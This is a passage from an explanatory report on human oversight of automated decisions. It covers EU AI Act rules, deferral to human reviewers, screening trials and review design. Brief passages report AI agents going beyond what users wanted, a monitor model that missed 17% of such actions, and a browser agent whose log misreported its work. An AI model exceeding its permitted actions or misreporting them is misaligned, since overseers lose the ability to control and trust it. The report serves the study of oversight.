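**Understanding and monitoring.** The system's stated average accuracy can mislead reviewers once that accuracy changes, as seems to have happened in the heart-sound trial. A display of recent errors would help more, if someone finds out which decisions were wrong. Knowing about a weakness may also not help when it shows up. EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It recommends safeguards that prevent a system from operating outside the conditions it can handle, because it is not enough for the operator to know its limits.

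**Awareness of automation bias** is the weakest duty because it concerns what overseers know rather than what they do. It still has some value, since explaining the bias in Skitka's flight simulator reduced it but did not remove it. The duty also makes it hard for a provider to argue later that the problem was unforeseeable.

Better tools don't necessarily help reviewers interpret outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from showing people explanations or the machine's confidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A provider could comply with the duty on interpreting outputs by adding an elaborate explanation screen, yet leave the reviewer no better at finding errors.

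An overseer needs a working override control and has to know when to use it. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that could push the nose down automatically. The EDPS reports that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, partly because they had too little information and training, and two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. An office reviewer also needs enough time for each file. Article 14 doesn't mention workload, but Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court could read "support" as including enough time.

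The power to stop a system is most valuable during a serious fault, when every further decision adds to the damage, but someone has to notice the fault first. Stopping the system doesn't help an individual applicant who has been wrongly refused. An inspector can check whether the stop button works before the system goes on sale.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because, as Zerilli and colleagues warn, two people monitoring together may each leave the work to the other. But EU or national law can lift the requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match can do most harm.

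### When these duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its high-risk rules, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

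Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further units of the same type and model, even if the provider sells them after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Private companies' systems have no such final date, so the companies have a reason to keep an old design, and possibly its faults, for as long as they can.

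The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators argued that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small firms. Reviewers can't rely on the weaker duty to get serious training before the high-risk rules begin.

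### Canada, the United States and Green's 41 policies

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that required or recommended human oversight of algorithms that governments use. They were 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

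Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs federal agencies, was among the policies that stressed discretion. For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, the 2021 version that Green quotes required specific points for human intervention and a human to make the final decision. This avoids the argument over "solely", because the decision's impact determines whether a person must decide, but that person can still sign the decision without reading it.

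In the United States, a Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. Courts have also relied on human discretion. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It also required the score to come with a written list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

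Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may only accompany a sentence the judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them. A defender of the court could reply that a score may prompt a judge to look again without determining the sentence. But that prompt also influences the judge, who may not be able to tell how strongly.

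Green first finds that people generally cannot do what these policies require. Green cites research on automation bias, as well as police in London who judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which shows that oversight meant to catch discrimination can add to it.

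Some of the policies may encourage bad overrides. Green reports that European and British guidance warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers agreed with the machine too often. Suppose an agency responded by expecting reviewers to override 10% of decisions, and its machine was right 95% of the time. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrected all 50 errors would also have to reverse 50 correct decisions to reach the target. There would still be 50 errors, but they would affect different people.

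The second finding is that oversight rules legitimise faulty systems. They reassure the public that somebody will catch the mistakes, and they move blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and not the software, although the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. Green therefore proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they justify it publicly and provide evidence that any human oversight works.

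The evidence supports the first finding as a warning, but not as a claim that review never works. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's call workers caught many errors, and a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm. Green also argues that a system too flawed to use without overrides should be improved or abandoned. The bird-picture experiment is a counterexample, since a machine less accurate than people still improved their results.

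Green supports the second finding with cases and an argument, but doesn't measure how many agencies adopted a system they would otherwise have rejected. Still, Green identifies a real danger in a rule that allows the use of a machine if a reviewer is present, regardless of how well the reviewer performs.

### What an imperfect duty can still achieve

The best reply to Green is that a legal duty can be useful even if reviewers miss many errors, because it gives people outside the organisation something to enforce. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA judgment that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a breach doesn't depend on the affected person invoking it. The organisation that controls the data must also be able to show that it follows the GDPR's basic principles. This partly answers the worry that reviewers become scapegoats, since the law places these duties on the organisation rather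 than the reviewer.

Breaches can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Litigation can also change a system for people who never sued. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simpler scoring model, opened a free account where people can see their data and score, and shortened the time it keeps negative data. It says these reforms address concerns that grew after the two CJEU rulings. Neither ruling required evidence that bank clerks were good at spotting errors.

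Explanations may be more useful to the people affected by a decision than to reviewers. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues from the SCHUFA judgment and national cases that AI whose results people can explain is essential to meeting the law's transparency duties. An explanation could help an applicant who knows that the agency has recorded somebody else's debt, though it does little for a clerk who has no new facts.

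These benefits come slowly and reach people unevenly. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, the regulator rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Someone who needs money for rent can't wait five years. Green also stresses that a right to human intervention after the decision relies on the injured person to act, and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so. Under the GDPR, the specific right to learn the logic behind a decision applies only if the decision counts as automated. An organisation that persuades a court that its reviewers play a real part may therefore owe the applicant less explanation.

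The amount of evidence the duty creates depends on what the organisation must record. An inspector may accept a log showing that a qualified person opened the file and clicked "approve", even though it reveals little about the review. A regulator or court would learn far more from the results of tests with planted errors, including whether the organisation knew its reviewers were missing most of them.

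## Choosing which cases go to a person

A reviewer who must look at every file has little time for the few that need it. An organisation can instead let the machine decide most cases and give people the rest, with enough time to decide them properly. Deferral is the rule by which a machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, that the European Commission considers human intervention in every decision cycle to be generally neither possible nor desirable.

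When a system defers only some cases to a person, it decides the rest without human involvement. If those decisions significantly affect people, the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions apply.

### From rejecting a case to deferring it

In 1970 Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a machine should decline to answer, or "reject", a case. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns one penalty to each wrong answer and another to each rejected case. The machine should reject a case when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

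Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case, no matter who handles it next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the penalty should depend on how good that person is at such cases. In their example, a model for detecting skin cancer often misjudges melanomas that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

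Madras and colleagues called their method "learning to defer", because the software learns from past cases both what to decide and when to pass a case to a person. The method can also take fairness into account. If a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should pass the doctor fewer of that group's cases. They tested the method on partly artificial data with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, and found that deferral could make the whole system more accurate, fairer or both.

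Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that total errors are lowest when the machine keeps a case only if its expected error is below the person's. They also allow for an extra cost of asking the person. Let *m* be the machine's chance of being wrong in a particular case and *p* the person's, let *R* be the cost of a review and *E* the cost of an error. Leaving the case with the machine costs *mE* on average, and passing it on costs *pE* + *R*. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when

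*m* − *p* > *R*/*E*

If a review costs £10 and an error costs £200, *R*/*E* is 0.05. The machine should then pass a case to a person only if the person's chance of error is more than five percentage points lower than its own.

Mozannar and Sontag train a model and its deferral rule together, so that a simple model can concentrate on the cases that people find difficult. But such a model may be poor at the cases it normally passes to them, so an organisation that later dismisses its experts can't just let the model decide everything.

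### Ten thousand cases

Suppose an agency has 9,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones. The machine is better at the easy cases and the person is better at the hard ones.

| Who decides | Errors in easy cases | Errors in hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 180 (2%) | 200 (20%) | 380 |
| Person decides all | 450 (5%) | 120 (12%) | 570 |
| Machine decides easy cases, person decides hard ones | 180 (2%) | 120 (12%) | 300 |
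| The same split, with a less accurate person | 180 (2%) | 220 (22%) | 400 |

Splitting the work produces complementarity, even though the person is much less accurate than the machine overall. The person also handles 1,000 files instead of 10,000. These 1,000 reviews prevent 80 errors, or one for every 12.5 reviews, so the split is worthwhile if an error costs more than 12.5 times as much as a review.

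The advantage is fragile. If the person's error rate on hard cases rises from 12% to 22%, the split does worse than the machine alone. An agency could easily miss this change, because the person's error rate over all 10,000 cases would rise only from 5.7% to 6.7%. The split depends on how well the person does on the cases the machine passes to them, and an average over all cases mostly hides that.

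### Sorting the cases

The agency has to sort easy cases from hard ones, usually by the machine's confidence in its answer. That confidence must be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer.

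The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the machine sends 1,000 cases to people and only 600 of them are hard, the total is 344 errors, which is still fewer than the 380 the machine would make alone. If the agency picked the 1,000 cases at random, about 100 would be hard and the total would be about 399. With these error rates, the split beats the machine alone only if at least 273 of the 1,000 cases are hard.

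Errors that the machine makes with high confidence are a bigger problem, because they never reach a person. Of the 300 errors that remain after a perfect split, 180 are in easy cases that nobody looks at, so hiring better people would not reduce them. Deferral is also a poor defence against sudden faults, because a faulty machine whose confidence scores stay high passes on no more cases than before. An organisation that switches to deferral gives up the protection that Allegheny County had when its call workers handled every report.

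It also loses information about how well the machine is doing. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that estimates the machine's reliability from the cases that experts review. If the system overestimates the machine's accuracy early on, it stops passing on a certain kind of case and never receives the reviews that would correct the estimate. They address this by having the system assume the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so it passes on more cases at first.

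An agency could also send people a random sample of the cases the machine would normally decide alone. But in the example above, 200 easy cases would contain about four machine errors, and an ordinary reviewer would add about ten more. The agency would need a more reliable check than its usual review, such as waiting to see how the cases turn out.

People are often most useful when they know something the machine doesn't, but this makes it even harder to choose which cases to send them. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that assigns cases must be able to tell where the person is better and where the machine is. In general, it can't do this fully if the person relies on information the system can't see.

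For example, suppose the machine is right in 85% of a certain type of claim. A clerk is right in 99% of those with a letter from the claimant and 70% of those without one. If half of the claimants send letters and the system doesn't record which claims have one, it can only use the clerk's average of 84.5%, which is below the machine's 85%, so it leaves all the claims with the machine. Assigning the claims with letters to the clerk would raise accuracy to 92%. The agency could record whether a letter has arrived, or let clerks take over cases when they have relevant information.

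### Busy and tired people

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how many files are already waiting. Saketos and colleagues count the delay that each new case causes to later ones, so their system sends fewer cases to a person as the queue grows. This uses scarce time efficiently but is hard to justify to a claimant, since whether a person reviews a claim might depend on how busy the agency is when it arrives. An agency that wants to treat like cases alike would need a fixed threshold and enough staff for busy periods.

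Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. By contrast, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most deferral methods wrongly treat a person's accuracy as fixed. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload was 50. In their model, each case sent to a person adds to that person's workload, and after a short warm-up period the person becomes less accurate.

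*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks how often the person has recently been right and adjusts how many cases it passes on. This method and Zhang and colleagues' method both beat standard ones, but only in tests with simulated experts.

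In a real office, such a system would constantly monitor employees and decide when they were fit to exercise judgement, which seems to conflict with the goal of keeping people in charge. A daily limit on cases, set by managers and staff, would prevent some of the same errors without giving the software this power.

Deferring only the hard cases to a person can make that person less accurate. The person's 12% error rate on hard cases may have been measured when most of the files were easy. A day of only hard cases is more tiring, and the person may lose skill at ordinary cases. The agency should measure the error rate again after it starts splitting the work.

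### No free lunch from combining answers

An agency could instead have both a person and a machine judge every case, and then combine their answers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is risky even if the confidence of both is perfectly calibrated.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the aim is to be right as often as possible. Each party gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule chooses an answer using only these probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases are like. They prove that any reliable rule must essentially always follow the same party rather than combine the two answers.

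An invented set of 150 cases shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Number of cases | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | All yes |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | All no |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | All no |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 yes, 30 no |

In this example, the person and the system are both calibrated. Across 150 cases, each gives a 90% probability of yes in 100 cases, of which 90 are yes, and 20% in the other 50, of which 10 are yes. Each gets 130 cases right alone. Following whichever is more confident gets only 120 right, because whenever they disagree, the more confident one gives 90% and is wrong. Averaging the two probabilities fails in the same way, because it gives 55% in those cases, which still leads to a yes.

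The parties' confidence is accurate on average, but not in the cases where they disagree. Someone with records of past disagreements could notice this and answer no whenever the two differ, which would get 140 cases right. Learning to defer relies on such records, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but the method has no guarantee if future cases differ from past ones. Peng and colleagues also point out that combining answers can work when the parties' judgements are independent, but nobody can generally ensure this when a person and a machine look at the same file.

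The theorem shows only that no rule for combining answers is safe in every situation, not that combining them usually fails. It also has an exception for certainty. One party can decide every case while the other overrides only when it is certain, because a calibrated party that is certain is always right. A clerk who has proof that a claimant has died can safely correct a machine that treats the claimant as alive. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that confidence may be far too high in the cases where the machine disagrees.

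### A second reader for some mammograms

The best evidence that assigning cases can work outside a laboratory comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

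Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight went to a second reader. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The final results cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that didn't find them and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial didn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. But its main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it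 did.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer being diagnosed afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient, in which case the higher sensitivity overstates the benefit. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks such harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation for the rise, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

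MASAI is strong evidence for using a machine to choose which cases need a second person, but at least one radiologist read every examination, so it doesn't support letting the machine decide alone. The machine also both assigned readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

A software update can also change who gets a second reader, even if nobody changes the rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at past screenings and found that the version MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Not all of the others were visible at the time, but any that were would have gone to a single reader with a reassuring score.

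Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University. England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

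### The radiologist or the machine, but rarely both

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested joint decisions more directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

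The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

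This seems to conflict with MASAI, where radiologists who saw the AI's marks did well. But MASAI compared them with pairs of radiologists, not with the AI alone or with a system that divided cases between radiologists and the AI. The tasks also differed. The X-ray experiment supports dividing cases when people are bad at using the machine's advice, and it gives a reason to think they often are. It doesn't show that a hospital can sort its cases well enough to get the benefit.

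### Remote assistance and approval prompts

An automated system can also send a question to a person and still make the decision itself. Waymo's driverless cars do this in unusual situations, such as a confusing arrangement of traffic cones. According to the company's *Fleet response* (2024), the car sends a request to a remote assistant, who can answer a question about the scene, point out a closed lane or propose a path. The car's software stays in control throughout and doesn't rely only on the assistant's answer.

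This arrangement uses people's ability to interpret odd scenes without making them drive over a network connection that might fail. It works best if the car can wait safely for an answer. It also has the usual weakness of deferral, since the car won't send a request if its software misreads a scene with high confidence. The remote assistant has little control, because the software determines when requests are sent and how the advice is used.

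Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often have the opposite problem of requesting approval too frequently. Many ask before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of these prompts. Most of the proposed actions may be harmless, but a user who refuses only one prompt in 14 may stop reading the prompts and approve a dangerous command.

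Anthropic responded by having a second AI model approve routine actions and block risky ones. In a small test on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, this model missed 17%. That is a poor result compared with users who read every prompt carefully, but it may be better than users who have stopped reading. Testing this would require measuring how many of the same actions users catch on an ordinary working day. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, always requiring a person's approval is safer than using the model's estimate of the risk.

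### Cases that should go to people anyway

High stakes don't always favour a human decision, though they are the most common reason for insisting on one. In the deferral formula, more serious errors make *R*/*E* smaller, so even a slight human advantage justifies a review. But if the machine makes fewer errors than the person, higher stakes are a reason to leave the decision with the machine.

High stakes are a reason to have a person decide when nobody knows the machine's error rate, as often happens with rare and serious cases, or when one type of mistake is much worse than the other. In the second situation, an agency can assign cases according to the outcome. Universal Credit's system, for example, can approve an advance without a person but can't refuse one.

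Dignity is a separate reason to send cases to people, but doing so can reduce accuracy. Suppose the agency in the earlier example sends 500 easy cases to people because the decisions are very personal. People get 25 of them wrong, whereas the machine would have got 10 wrong. The 15 extra errors fall on the claimants whose dignity the agency wants to respect, which is a good argument for letting them choose. Some would prefer to speak to a person, others to get the more accurate decision. The agency must offer the choice clearly and before the decision.

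Other decisions have no correct answer for a machine to learn. An official may have to judge whether a parent's illness excuses a missed deadline, then explain that judgement to the family. The formula can't be applied here because neither the official nor the software has a measurable error rate. Züger and colleagues found a similar need in consumer lending, where they propose "special case handling" as a distinct role for people. They note that banks define a good credit decision as one that is profitable, rarely leads to default and complies with the law, while others may add standards such as non-discrimination. If software learns when to defer to a person from data on loan defaults alone, it won't account for those other standards.

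Somebody therefore has to list the cases that always go to a person. For public decisions, lawmakers or a regulator should set the main categories, as Canada did when it required a human decision in high-impact cases. The software's developer shouldn't write the list, because it has a commercial interest in keeping the list short. A short list also saves the agency money. The agency can set the deferral threshold for the remaining cases, and its staff should be able to add a type of case that the machine keeps getting wrong.

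The list also has to match the number of staff, or the claimants on it will get a human decision in name only.

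## Designing the review so that errors can be found

Sending the right cases to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer can't tell what is wrong with them. Many designs are meant to help reviewers find errors. Some do, though usually less than their advocates hope, and a few make reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

### Four things a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through,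 which someone exhausted or hopelessly bored may lack. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, because a racist official overseeing university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still reverse fair decisions.

| Condition | How a review can lack it | Features that help supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The office ignores objections by default | An override that takes effect, and time to use it |
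| Epistemic access | The reviewer sees only the machine's account | Original evidence, judging first, displayed uncertainty, explanations |
| Self-control | Attention fades during a long run of correct cases | Breaks, rotation, manual practice, planted cases |
| Fitting intentions | Targets reward quick agreement | Targets that leave room to disagree, reasons for every decision |

On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so a reviewer who lacks any one of them should not be blamed for a missed error. The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

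The four conditions are more useful for explaining why a review failed than for confirming in advance that one will work. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree, and they don't say how much power or knowledge is enough. Most of the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm had authority, information and presumably good intentions. One can say that they didn't know enough, but this was clear only from their results.

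### Judging before the machine's answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

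| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that after a correct suggestion, people were right about 72% of the time without a forcing step and about 67% with one. In the override formula, the steps seem to have raised both *c*, the share of errors corrected, and *f*, the share of correct answers spoiled. On these rough figures, the steps would lower accuracy if the machine were right more than about 80% of the time. They could still be worthwhile where the machine's errors are more serious than those people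 introduce by overriding it.

The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a simple delay. Judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a system protects people from its errors and how much they like it. Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex but liked them only slightly less on average (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), a difference that could be chance. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly a correlation: people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit most from the forcing steps on the full task, which included choosing the substitute, but the others gained nearly as much on choosing the ingredient alone.

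Reviewers may also prefer a less effective design. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental effort, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful.

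Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, an organisation can still use it on a random sample of files to measure effective control without slowing down every case.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the machine

A reviewer who reads only the machine's account can check whether the account makes sense, but not whether it is true. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent listed its steps and took screenshots as it worked. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping basket and believed this, although the browser showed only two. On a harder task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

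In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. They found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of how the agent had worked. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Such small groups can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but a manager who judged the interface by speed and user confidence would have thought it a clear success.

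Access to other evidence helps only if people look for the right thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed silent defects but still felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A benefits officer would make the same mistake by confirming that every box on a form is filled in without comparing the stated income with a payslip.

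The screen should therefore show the payslip next to the figure the software took from it, and the clerk should be able to phone the claimant when the two disagree. In principle, this remedy has the strongest case because it gives the reviewer new facts, like those that helped Allegheny County's call workers. But it is expensive, because someone has to collect and read the documents and the organisation has to store more personal data.

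### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations are supposed to expose bad reasoning, so that people trust the AI only when they should. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a real chance to correct the other. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the AI.

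For the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. This pattern, in which people working with an AI do better than either does alone, is called complementarity, and it appeared in all three tasks. Adding explanations produced no significant gain in any of them. On the beer reviews, people who saw the main kind of explanation were right 88% of the time.

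Explanations had little effect on average accuracy because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation did worse when the AI was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy.

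The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Displaying the machine's confidence is an easier way to tell reviewers where to look. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. But everyone who worked with the AI saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the display contributed. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which office reviewers seldom do. The researchers first had to correct the AI's confidence scores because they were poorly calibrated, and even the corrected scores would have reassured people about the eighth mistake in each set.

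A system can also show uncertainty by offering a shortlist. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. Otherwise a person picks from the set. On certain tasks this made the combined decisions more accurate, presumably because the shortlist rules out some human errors without telling the person which answer to accept. Because the person cannot choose an answer outside the list, the method suits tasks with known categories better than decisions about unusual circumstances.

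### Planted cases

People are worse at finding things that rarely occur. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. The planted cases used to measure reviewers may also counter this effect by making targets more common.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes when only one display in ten contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each extra display. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose from 68% to 76%. Few other remedies have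 raised *c* without also raising *f*.

The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that were never planted. When students searched for both T and O but only one of them appeared in the planted displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew the students' eyes to similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the display. If this carries over to office work, planting files with the wrong income will help clerks notice wrong incomes but not mistaken identities. Reading a file is very different from scanning letters, so the result doesn't prove that planting works in an office, but it is a reason to vary the planted errors. Planting at the same rate would also add a fifth to the reviewers' workload.

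Airports have used planted cases for years. Software projects a stored image of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener soon learns that the threat was not real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport it studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats.

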